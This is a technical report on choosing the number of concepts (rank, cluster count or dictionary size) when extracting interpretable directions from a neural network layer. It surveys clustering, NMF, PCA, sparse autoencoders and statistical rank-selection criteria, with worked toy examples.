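# How many concepts to extract from a neural network layer: factorization rank, cluster count and dictionary size

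## What is being counted when a method extracts concepts from a layer?

Concept extraction is a family of techniques for describing what a trained neural network represents. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the numbers one layer produces, and applies an algorithm that breaks them into recurring parts. People then look at the inputs in which each part is strongest and try to name what it represents, such as a dog's snout, legal language or the colour red. The researcher doesn't need to list the concepts in advance but does have to choose the number of parts, and published choices differ enormously. Studies that applied clustering or matrix factorization to image classifiers usually asked for a few dozen parts per class of object. Sparse autoencoders, now a common tool for large language models, have thousands to millions for a single layer. Whether any of these numbers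 is correct depends on what is being counted, which researchers have defined in several ways.

### Activations and directions

For each input, or each piece of one (a fragment of a word, a patch of an image), a layer produces a vector of d numbers, called the activation. In a large language model, d is in the thousands. Each of the d positions is called a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem rare in large language models, and many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

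Directions have worked better than single neurons as units for concepts. In early word-prediction networks, subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", so adding roughly the same vector turned male words into their female counterparts. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent properties as directions in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every property is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Most concept extraction can still work, because it only needs directions to capture much of what the layer represents.

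In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and M is the unknown number of features. A concept is a direction or cluster that a method extracts from activations and that a person can interpret. The literature uses both terms more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features, and attributes the inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also allow concepts that people have no name for. The distinction matters for counting because a method always returns exactly as many concepts as the researcher requested, regardless of M.

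### One equation and four constraints

Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and d columns. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods all approximate this matrix in the same form:

A ≈ UVᵀ

V has d rows and m columns, and each column is one concept, written as a vector in the layer's space. U has n rows and m columns, and its entries give the amount of each concept in each activation. Activation i is therefore roughly uᵢ₁v₁ + uᵢ₂v₂ + … + uᵢₘvₘ. The algorithm chooses U and V to minimize the total squared difference between A and UVᵀ. V is the dictionary, and the researcher has to set its size, m.

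The equation alone does not give a unique set of concepts. Inserting any invertible m × m matrix and its inverse between U and Vᵀ changes the concepts but leaves the product the same. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which determines what kind of thing a concept is.

In k-means clustering, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each activation belongs to exactly one cluster. The columns of V are the cluster centres, and m is the number of clusters (the k in k-means). Here, a concept is a region where activations are concentrated. Fel and colleagues see a weakness in this, because a photograph showing two things still gets only one concept.

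Principal component analysis (PCA) instead requires the columns of V to be orthogonal and of length one. Researchers normally subtract the mean activation first. Here m is the number of components to keep, which cannot exceed d. Eckart, Young and Mirsky proved that no other dictionary of the same size gives a smaller error. The components are the directions along which the data vary most. Fel and colleagues note that if every photograph in a set of dogs shows a dog's head, PCA may therefore miss the head, because it contributes little variation. The coefficients can also be negative, and a negative amount of a concept such as "dog" is hard to interpret. However, going from m to m + 1 components leaves the first m unchanged. The other three methods don't guarantee this, which causes much of the difficulty in choosing m.

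Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in U or V. It suits layers that end in a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Concepts can't cancel each other out, so they have to add up to the activation, and several can be present at once. Practitioners call m the rank. *ConSim* (2025), a comparison of concept-based explanations, points out a practical drawback: describing a new input requires solving a new optimization problem.

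A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network. Its encoder computes the row of U for an activation a in one pass, typically as z = ReLU(Wᵀ(a − b₀) + b), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as Vz + b₀, where W, V and the offsets b and b₀ are all learned. Each of the m entries of z, with its column of V, is a latent, and m is the autoencoder's width. Only a few latents may be active on any one input. Some designs impose this sparsity with a hard cap, and others add a penalty on the total activity. Papers write the number of active latents as L0 or k, but this report uses s to avoid confusion with the cluster count. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) attributes the recent attention to SAEs to the fact that researchers can train them in small batches by gradient descent and easily extend them to data they were not trained on.

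Fel and colleagues also compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images from each of ten classes. On ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error, 0.54 against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But none of its coefficients were zero, while 44% of the NMF coefficients and 95% of the k-means ones were. PCA was also the least stable when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, scoring 0.38 against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means (lower is better). They prefer NMF as a compromise. That choice rests on a judgement about what makes a description good, since PCA would be the best of the three by reconstruction error alone.

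### Four photographs in two dimensions

A toy layer with d = 2 illustrates the role of m. Its first number is large when a photograph contains a dog, and its second is large when the photograph contains water. Four photographs produce these vectors: a dog on a lawn gives (5, 0), a dog paddling at the edge of a lake (4, 3), a dog swimming (3, 4), and an empty lake (0, 5). The squared entries sum to 100, so squared errors can be read as percentages of that total. K-means gives the following results.

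| m | Cluster centres | What a person might call them | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4.5) | mostly dog; mostly water | 10 |
| 3 | (5, 0), (3.5, 3.5) and (0, 5) | dog; dog in water; water | 1 |
| 4 | the four activations themselves | one name per photograph | 0 |

The error falls each time m increases, and it reaches zero at m = 4 only because the dictionary is now a copy of the data. With two clusters, no concept represents dog alone, and the closest is a blend of mostly dog with some lake. A clean dog concept appears at m = 3, together with a new one for dogs in water. Someone who labelled the first cluster "dog" at m = 2 and kept the label after raising m would be applying it to a different concept.

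An SAE with no offset (b₀ = 0) and only one active latent at a time (s = 1) could do no better than the table, because its best directions point at the k-means centres. NMF can combine concepts, so it needs only two to reach zero error. Its directions are (1, 0), "dog", and (0, 1), "water", and it rebuilds the paddling dog exactly as four parts dog and three parts water. PCA without the mean subtraction also reaches zero error with two directions, but they are (0.71, 0.71), roughly "dog or water", and (0.71, −0.71), "more dog than water". The swimming dog and the empty lake have negative amounts of the second direction.

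Without an offset, describing the same four activations exactly takes two concepts if concepts can combine and four if they cannot. A value of m is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding value of s.

### Dictionaries larger than the layer

Two of the dictionaries in that table have more entries than the layer has dimensions. Researchers call a dictionary with m greater than d overcomplete, and the ratio m/d its expansion factor. The extra entries let each activation be rebuilt from fewer entries at a time. They are never necessary for reconstruction alone, since d orthogonal directions can rebuild any activation in the layer perfectly. Overcomplete dictionaries predate SAEs. Fel and colleagues observe that the older methods, which extract a small dictionary for each class separately, usually end up with more concepts than dimensions once the classes are pooled.

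There is also reason to think that the network's own features outnumber its dimensions. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that cannot all be orthogonal. This is mostly impossible for features that are always active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number h. One feature pushes h up to 1 and the other pushes it down to −1, so the sign of h shows which feature is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the other, this happens for one input in ten thousand.

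Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These arrangements cause interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. A ReLU can remove much of this interference as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks. How many features could fit into a layer of realistic size is a separate question, which matters for the width of SAEs.

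Even in the one-number case, where everything about the system is known, the count depends on how the features are read out. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of h leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are, whereas a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. Someone who requires an accurate linear readout would therefore count no features in superposition, while someone who accepts a ReLU would count two.

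### Three meanings of "the right number"

When a paper calls some value of m right, or too small, it may be making any of three claims.

One is about the readable number, the number of concepts that serves a person with a particular job to do, and it varies with the job. Fel and colleagues mean this number when they describe the goal of extraction as a small set of interpretable concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) used NMF to build an interpretable classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used 3,000 concepts, a number they tied to the count of classes. A selection step then left 21 of them in use on an average image, and accuracy was 79.0%, against 79.6% without that step and 80.9% for the original network. A person checking one decision therefore reads about 21 concepts, while a person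 auditing the whole classifier faces 3,000, and no measurement of the network could show that either number is wrong for its purpose.

Another claim is about the best-fitting number, the m that describes the activations best under a stated model of how they arise. Error keeps falling as m grows, so choosing this number always requires a rule for when to stop adding concepts, and statisticians have several. Once the model and the rule are fixed, the best-fitting number is objective, but it may not determine a single set of concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a simplified example. Suppose a layer has only two possible states, each occurring on half of all inputs. There may be two equally common concepts, each always producing its own state. Or one concept may be present on three quarters of inputs and produce the first state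 two times in three, while another is present on the remaining quarter and always produces the second state. Both accounts predict the same data, so collecting more would not distinguish them. Choosing between them requires restricting in advance which models are allowed, and any conclusion about the concepts then depends on that restriction.

The most ambitious claim is about M, the number of features that the network uses. Fit and readability are at best indirect evidence for M. A direction that is easy to describe, for example, may have no effect on later layers. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant, meaning that raising or lowering it should change the network's behaviour in the matching way. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, with separate steps for showing that a value can be read from the activations, recovering its direction, and showing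 by intervention that it affects behaviour. Elhage and colleagues knew M in their toy networks because they had generated the five features themselves, but nobody has such a list for a real network.

M may also not be a definite number. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully happy with any of them. If a feature is any function of the input, the number of features is unlimited. If it is a property that people can understand, M depends on people and excludes any properties that a protein-folding network may use but chemists have not discovered. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It is also unclear how to count the circle of weekdays, which could be one two-dimensional feature, two features, or seven.

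The number of concepts in the four photographs can differ under each meaning. A person sorting holiday pictures might well want three, with dogs in water as a separate group. The best-fitting number is two if concepts may combine. M depends on what the rest of the network does with the layer. If a later neuron fires only when dog and water are both high, there is a case for counting "dog in water" as a third feature that the network uses. That argument doesn't apply if later layers always treat the two numbers separately. The matrix A is the same either way, so no factorization of it, at any m, could reveal how later layers use the two numbers.

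## How did clustering and NMF methods set the number?

Researchers who extracted concepts with k-means or NMF mostly set m by convention. Between 2019 and 2023 the main methods were ACE, ICE and CRAFT for image classifiers and COCKATIEL for text classifiers. The three image methods handle one class at a time, so m is the number of concepts per class, and the published values run from 5 to 50. Only the work on ICE compared several values. The only support offered for any final choice is a remark about ACE that the chosen value gave the best results.

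### ACE: 25 clusters and a filter

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a method for explaining how an image classifier recognises a class, such as police vans, without asking people to supply examples of each concept. ACE starts with 50 photographs of the class and cuts each one into segments at three scales (15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph), which gives about 7,250 segments per class. It uses three scales so that some segments hold whole objects and others only a texture or colour. ACE then passes each segment through the network at full input size, padded with grey, and records its activation at one late layer.

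K-means sorts these activations into 25 clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster centre, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250. They also discarded whole clusters that seemed unrepresentative of the class. A cluster survived if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its segments came from more than half of the photographs.
- Its segments came from more than a quarter of the photographs, and it had more than 50 segments.
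- It had more than 100 segments.

The sizes must be those before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments. The filter removes clusters such as one formed from a patch of grass in a single police van photograph, where the segments look alike but have little to do with police vans. ACE therefore returns at most 25 concepts, and the number can vary from class to class.

Ghorbani and colleagues arrived at 25 by trial and error. They also tested DBSCAN and affinity propagation, which don't need a preset cluster count. Affinity propagation typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then merged in a second round of clustering. They report that k-means with 25 clusters, followed by the trimming and filtering, worked best, but they don't say how they measured this and give no results for any other cluster count. Affinity propagation also has a setting that makes the clusters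 finer or coarser, so its 30 to 70 clusters are not a better estimate of a natural cluster count.

About 30 participants tested ACE's concepts by picking out the image that did not belong from sets of six. They were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. This is good evidence that the surviving clusters were coherent, but not that 25 clusters are better than 15 or 40. Narrower clusters tend to be more coherent, so a larger m would usually score better on a test of coherence alone.

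In one of its failures, ACE returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea for a single class, all with similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether they belong in a single "ocean" concept. A person reading the explanation would probably want one concept, but the network could still have three features for it. Ghorbani and colleagues also suggested tuning ACE's settings for each class in future work, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city.

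Changing m affects even the five concepts that ACE ranks highest, because k-means redraws all of its clusters. The exact value may still have seemed unimportant because people saw only a few of the concepts. ACE ranks them by the share of the class's photographs in which a small push towards the concept raises the network's score for the class. Keeping only the top five was enough to recover about 80% of the network's original accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. A few surplus clusters at the bottom of the ranking therefore do little harm if the reader looks only at the top five.

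*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, uses the same number of photographs and three segment scales as the original ACE, but its default is 10 clusters per class instead of 25. The user can change it.

### ICE: the effect of going from 5 to 50

A late layer of an image classifier usually keeps a coarse grid of positions, with a vector of numbers at each one. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) treated each vector as a separate activation, so the photographs did not need to be cut up. Its method, ICE, gathers the vectors from all the training photographs of one class and factorizes them with NMF. ICE can also rebuild an approximate activation from the amounts of each concept and pass it to the rest of the network, which shows how much the explanation has lost.

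Zhang and colleagues measured this loss in two ways. One was the share of photographs for which the network still predicted the same class. The other was the relative error in the class score:

relative error = Σ|F(i) − F̂(i)| / Σ|F(i)|

Here F(i) is the network's original score for photograph i, F̂(i) is its score with the rebuilt activation, and the sums run over all the photographs.

They calculated both for m from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, using ResNet50 networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on 200 bird species. The experiment took about 1,000 hours of computing. Fidelity improved with m for NMF, PCA and k-means. PCA was the most faithful and k-means the least. NMF was close to PCA but fell further behind at larger m, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to NMF readjusting all of its directions whenever m rises. With 30 or more concepts per class, classifying from the activations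 rebuilt by NMF or PCA reduced accuracy by 2–5%.

Fidelity improved all the way to 50, so it does not identify a best value. A researcher can instead decide how much fidelity an application needs and take the smallest m that provides it. Zhang and colleagues mention that ICE's settings could be learned automatically from such a requirement. They also warn that greater fidelity can reduce interpretability, so the smallest m that meets the requirement might still be too large for a person to use.

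Zhang and colleagues used m = 10 in their study with people, without applying any such rule or giving a reason. They showed participants the five concepts with the most weight in the network's decision. Each of the 157 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted and chose which of the five it matched, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across three combinations of network and dataset, average accuracy was 63–81% for NMF, 45–79% for k-means and 38–57% for PCA. NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three combinations but significantly better than k-means in only one. This supports NMF over PCA at m = 10. It remains unknown whether people would still recognise NMF's concepts at m = 50, where fidelity was highest.

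### CRAFT: 25 concepts that can be split

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) criticised ICE for finding concepts tied to a position in the image, so that grass at the top and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. That would inflate m, but ICE uses one dictionary for all positions, so it would separate the two only if the network's vectors for them differed. CRAFT takes random crops from the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones. It averages each crop's grid of vectors into a single vector, then applies NMF.

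CRAFT uses 25 concepts per class. The number appears in an appendix passage about computing gradients efficiently, where it matters only because it is far smaller than the size of an input image. Fel, Picard and colleagues used 25 in all their experiments, gave no reason for it and tested no other value. ACE also uses 25, but they don't say whether they took the number from there.

Their answer to the problem of granularity was to let people split a concept after extracting it. The procedure works as follows:

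1. Factorize the activations of a class's crops at a late layer. This gives the amount of every concept in every crop.
2. Choose a concept that is hard to understand.
3. Find the 90th percentile of that concept's amounts and keep only the crops strictly above it. These are the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest.
4. Run these crops through the network again and record their activations at an earlier layer.
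5. Factorize the new activations with NMF. The resulting directions are sub-concepts of the original one, and any of them can go through the same steps again.

Moving to an earlier layer matters because a classifier gradually merges the activations of images in the same class to make its classes easy to separate by the final layer. Different concepts blend together in the process. Raising m at the late layer cannot recover a distinction that has been lost there, but an earlier layer may still contain it. Splitting also leaves the other 24 concepts unchanged, whereas a higher rank would change all of them.

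The recursion makes the total number of concepts open-ended. With 25 concepts at every level, splitting each concept of one class once would produce 625 sub-concepts. In practice a person would split only the concepts they find unclear, so the total depends on their judgment. They also have to choose an earlier layer and decide when to stop. The sub-concepts don't help count the concepts in the late layer, because they are directions in a different layer.

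Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 73 volunteers, about half of whom worked in machine learning. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better.

| Result | Machine learning experts (36) | Others (37) |
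|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop out, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop out, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the first task was small, and it was statistically significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18). The preference in the second task was clear for both groups (p < 0.001), but it is weak evidence about the right level of detail. A narrow group that contains a crop will usually resemble it more than a broad group does, so people might well prefer sub-sub-concepts to sub-concepts for the same reason. A stricter test would compare the sub-concepts with equally narrow concepts from a single factorization at a higher rank. CRAFT's experiments could not include that comparison because m was fixed at 25.

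Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the readable number. Participants studied explanations of a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on new images without help. Fel, Picard and colleagues divided the participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. CRAFT scored 1.53 and ACE 1.15 for a classifier of huskies and wolves, and 1.15 and 1.05 for one that identified leaves. For one that distinguished two species of fox, they scored 0.87 and 0.78, so participants did slightly worse with either method than people who saw no explanations. Repeating the experiment at several values of m would show directly how many concepts are most useful for a given task. *ConSim*, a later comparison, varied m in a related test.

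### Text classifiers

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) brought the same approach to text. It applies NMF to the last layer of a text classifier, ranks the concepts as CRAFT does, by how much the output varies when their amounts vary, and then estimates how much each part of the text contributes to each concept. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the method, describes these as three separate parts, and only the NMF step requires choosing m.

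Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL on sentiment analysis, including reviews that give opinions on several aspects of a product, and found that its concepts matched human ones better than those of competing methods did. Choosing the m that gives the best match would favor larger dictionaries, which have more chances to contain a good match by luck, and the result would reflect the categories that people already had in mind. Jourdan and colleagues therefore also checked that the concepts were faithful to the network.

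### Do the same concepts come back?

Fel and colleagues tested whether PCA, k-means and NMF extract similar concepts from different sets of images. If the concepts change substantially with the choice of images, it makes little sense to treat their number as a fact about the layer. They ran each method repeatedly on subsets of 1,000 images, paired the concepts from different runs to get the closest overall match, and compared the directions within each pair. The table gives the resulting stability scores for all three networks (lower is more stable).

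| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The methods rank in the same order on every network, with large gaps between them, but part of the difference may come from geometry. After a ReLU, all activations are non-negative, and photographs of the same class tend to produce similar ones. The centres of two different clusters can therefore point in nearly the same direction, so a wrong pairing lowers k-means's score only slightly. It lowers PCA's score much more, because PCA's directions are at right angles to each other.

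Fel and colleagues do not give m for this comparison, but it can be estimated from the k-means results. Only one in m of the k-means coefficients is non-zero, so the reported 95% of zeros is consistent, after rounding, with any m from 19 to 22. m was probably 20, and presumably all three methods used it. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with only ten latents to illustrate the concepts for a single class.

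They varied the layer and found that the last one gave the best results overall, but they did not vary m. The scores therefore measure how repeatable each method is only at around 20 concepts per class. NMF might be more stable at 5 or much less stable at 100. Statisticians can choose m by repeating the same kind of measurement at many values.

Instability can also come from the algorithm. Computing the best NMF exactly is impractical, so software finds an approximate solution, which may not be unique. Fel, Picard and colleagues saw little variation between runs of CRAFT but noted that this wasn't guaranteed. A principled count would need stable results across runs, but stability wouldn't be enough, since an algorithm can return the same arbitrary division of the data every time.

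### From one class to a whole layer

A count per class is a poor guide to how many concepts a layer has in total. 25 concepts look few compared with the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet50's last layer. The table shows the totals for some of the values above if a researcher pools the concepts extracted for every class.

| Concepts per class | Number of classes | Pooled total | Total divided by 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
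| 10 (ICE's study with people), birds | 200 | 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 (lowest value tested for ICE), ImageNet | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.4 |
| 10 (ICE's study with people), ImageNet | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 25 (CRAFT), ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 12.2 |
| 50 (highest value tested for ICE), ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 24.4 |

The last column is the expansion factor of the pooled dictionary. On ImageNet, even three concepts per class would add up to more concepts than the layer has dimensions. Much of the apparent difference between "a few dozen" and "many thousands" of concepts therefore comes from counting the first per class and the second per layer.

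The pooled dictionary is also sparse, because an explanation of one photograph uses only the concepts of the class being explained. If m was 20 in the comparison by Fel and colleagues, the 44% of zeros for NMF on ResNet50 means about 11 active concepts per image, out of 20,000 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Unlike in an ordinary sparse dictionary, all 11 have to come from the same class. A photograph of a dog on a boat gets either dog concepts or boat concepts, depending on which class the researcher wants to explain.

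However, the pooled total overstates the number of distinct concepts in the layer because it counts many of them more than once. For the chain saw class, CRAFT's most relevant concepts appeared to be the engine, the saw blade, the human head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. The last four could easily occur in dozens of other classes, each time as a separate entry. Merging the duplicates would require a rule for when two similar directions are the same concept, which is also the unresolved question with ACE's three kinds of sea.

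Extracting concepts one class at a time can also miss some. ACE's filter removes any concept that appears in only a few photographs of a class. Snow, for example, might be rare in each of several hundred classes but common across the dataset, and ACE could then discard it from all of them. Factorizing all the classes together would be more likely to find it.

Some later work uses a single dictionary for all classes. Schrodi and colleagues extracted 3,000 concepts for their ImageNet classifier, or three per class. This is far fewer than CRAFT's 25, partly because classes can share concepts. Researchers have also begun to use formal rules to set the number. The 2025 SuperActivator paper uses the elbow rule, which looks for the point where adding clusters no longer reduces the error by much. The rule gave 1,000 clusters for tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides its input, and 50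 for whole inputs.

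## Can statistics find the right rank or cluster count?

The elbow rule is one of many formal ways to choose m. Psychologists were using a version of it by the 1960s to decide how many factors explained a set of test scores. Statisticians have since developed other rules, and a few often recover the right number when the data consist of a small number of components plus random noise. On real images these rules give very different answers, and the activations of a whole layer violate several of their assumptions.

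### Rank, non-negative rank and the number of components

The rank of a matrix is the smallest m for which A = UVᵀ holds exactly, with any numbers allowed in U and V. The non-negative rank is the smallest m that works when U and V cannot contain negative numbers. Suppose a layer has four neurons, for dogs, cats, grass and snow, and four photographs produce these activations:

| Photograph | Dog | Cat | Grass | Snow |
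|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on snow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat on grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat on snow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Cat on snow" equals "dog on snow" plus "cat on grass" minus "dog on grass", so the four photographs need only three directions and their rank is 3. Without subtraction, a concept can only be used to rebuild photographs that contain everything in it. Three such concepts cannot rebuild all four photographs, so the non-negative rank is 4.

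The rank and the non-negative rank are of little use on real data. A little random noise in every entry is enough to raise the rank to its maximum. Eswar, Hayashi and colleagues found a rank of 783 for a matrix of 1,000 clothing images with 784 pixels each (*On Rank Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2024). The non-negative rank is at least as high, and computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large matrix.

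A researcher usually wants the number of components, m, in A = UVᵀ + noise. The matrix A alone does not determine m, because m depends on what the researcher counts as noise.

Even without noise, the number of parts a person would count can differ from both the ordinary rank and the non-negative rank. The Swimmer dataset, a standard test for NMF, has 256 images of a stick figure with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. A person would count 16 limb positions and the torso, 17 parts in total. But every image contains the torso, so it can be merged into the four positions of one limb, and 16 non-negative directions can rebuild every image exactly. If subtraction is allowed, 13 directions are enough. Nebgen, Vangara and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Network for Determination of Latent Dimensionality in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, take 16 as the correct number,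 while *On Rank Selection in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Using Concordance* (2023) takes 17. Each paper reports that its method found the number it takes as correct.

### How the main criteria work

The **elbow** is the point where a plot of reconstruction error against m flattens. For the dog and lake photographs, k-means has an error of 28 with one cluster, 10 with two, 1 with three and 0 with four. Most people would probably see the elbow at three clusters, but two is also defensible because the largest drop is from one cluster to two. Eswar and colleagues call the test subjective because a curve can have several elbows.

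**Gap statistic.** Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed this in 2001 as a way of making the elbow less subjective. It compares the error with the error on random data that have no clusters:

Gap(m) = average of log W(m) on random data − log W(m) on the real data

Here W(m) is the squared error within the clusters, and the random points are spread evenly over the same range as the real ones. Error falls with m on both, but falls faster on the real data until m reaches the number of clusters. The rule is to take the smallest m whose gap is at least the gap at m + 1 minus a margin for simulation error. Unlike many criteria, it can return a single cluster.

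**Silhouette.** This measures how well each point fits its cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average distance to the other points in the same cluster is a, and b is the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 indicate well-separated clusters. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention, and the researcher picks the m with the highest average. The four photographs give:

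| m | Clusters | Silhouettes (lawn, paddling, swimming, empty lake) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | lawn and paddling; swimming and lake | 0.45, −0.07, −0.07, 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 3 | lawn; paddling and swimming; lake | 0, 0.55, 0.55, 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | one per photograph | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With two clusters, the paddling dog is 3.16 from the dog on the lawn, so a = 3.16. It is 1.41 from the swimming dog and 4.47 from the empty lake, which average to b = 2.94. Its silhouette is (2.94 − 3.16) / 3.16 = −0.07, which means it is closer on average to the other cluster than to its own. The average silhouette is highest at m = 3, but NMF needs only two concepts to rebuild the same photographs, so the best number of groups here differs from the number of concepts that make up the photographs.

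**Stability across runs.** If m is right, repeated runs of NMF from random starting points should group the data in the same way. The cophenetic correlation measures this agreement. Each run assigns every activation to the concept with the largest weight in it. The researcher records how often each pair of activations falls in the same group, builds a tree of nested clusters from these frequencies, and calculates how closely distances in the tree match the distances given by the frequencies. If every run gives the same groups, the score is 1.

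However, more than one cluster count may give a stable grouping. *On Rank Selection in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Using Concordance* discusses gene activity in 38 leukaemia patients. Two clusters separate the two main types of leukaemia, three also divide one type into T-cell and B-cell cases, and four divide the B-cell cases again. The cophenetic correlation drops substantially only after four clusters, so it gives little reason to choose between two, three and four.

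In **cross-validation**, the researcher hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest and measures the error on the hidden part. Hiding a whole row of A doesn't work for NMF, because the fit would have no information about that row of U. Researchers usually hide individual entries scattered across the matrix instead. Error on the visible entries keeps falling as m grows, but error on the hidden ones starts to rise once the extra concepts are fitting noise.

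**Penalized likelihood.** AIC and BIC add a charge for each parameter to a measure of fit. If a model has p parameters, N independent observations and likelihood L, the formulas are:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L

Lower is better. The BIC penalty has a Bayesian justification. As Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis*, explain, it approximates the result of averaging the fit over all possible parameter values instead of using only the best ones. A model with more parameters spreads its bets more widely, so it has to fit much better to come out ahead. For NMF, one common version of BIC adds the same penalty for each concept to the logarithm of the squared error:

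log(squared error) + m × (n + d)/(nd) × log(nd/(n + d))

**Singular value threshold.** The singular values of A measure how strongly the data extend in each principal direction. Random noise produces many small singular values of predictable size, so the researcher can estimate m by counting the singular values above a cutoff. Gavish and Donoho derived the best cutoff for uncorrelated Gaussian noise, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median singular value. The method does not account for the non-negativity constraint in NMF, but it needs only one decomposition of A, while the other criteria need at least one factorization, and usually several, for every m.

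### Tests on data with a known number

Eswar and colleagues compared several of these criteria on synthetic matrices and on images. They built each 100 by 600 synthetic matrix from 10 components, added noise at ten levels, from 1% to 37% of the largest entry, and tried every m from 1 to 20. For the images, they used 1,000 pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of ten kinds of clothing, and tried 20 values of m from 1 to 200.

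| Criterion | Synthetic matrices with Gaussian noise (correct answer 10) | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value threshold | correct up to about 13% noise, then too low | 165 |
| Cross-validation, hidden entries | too high at first, then correct up to about 25% noise | 85 |
| Lowest reconstruction error | never correct | 120 |
| BIC | never correct | 120 |
| CORCONDIA, a test of whether the concepts overlap | never correct | 5 |

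When the noise was always positive, the singular value threshold was correct at every noise level. Eswar and colleagues recommend trying the threshold first, partly because it is faster, and using cross-validation when the data are noisy. On one synthetic matrix, the threshold took 0.004 seconds and cross-validation took almost 14 minutes.

The result for reconstruction error is little evidence for or against the elbow rule. Eswar and colleagues wanted a procedure without human judgement, so they took the m with the lowest error, which will almost always be the largest m tested. They report that the elbow was obvious by eye at the lowest noise level. On Fashion-MNIST, their procedure picked 120 instead of 200 only because the software began to fail at high ranks.

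On Fashion-MNIST, the estimates range from 5 to 165, and nobody knows the right number. Eswar and colleagues expected it to be closer to 10, the number of clothing categories, than to the full rank of 783. They also used the concepts at each m to sort the images into ten clusters, and compared these with the real categories. The match was about equally good from m = 5 to m = 200, so the exact number hardly mattered for that task. One measure of the match was highest at m = 5 and another at m = 70.

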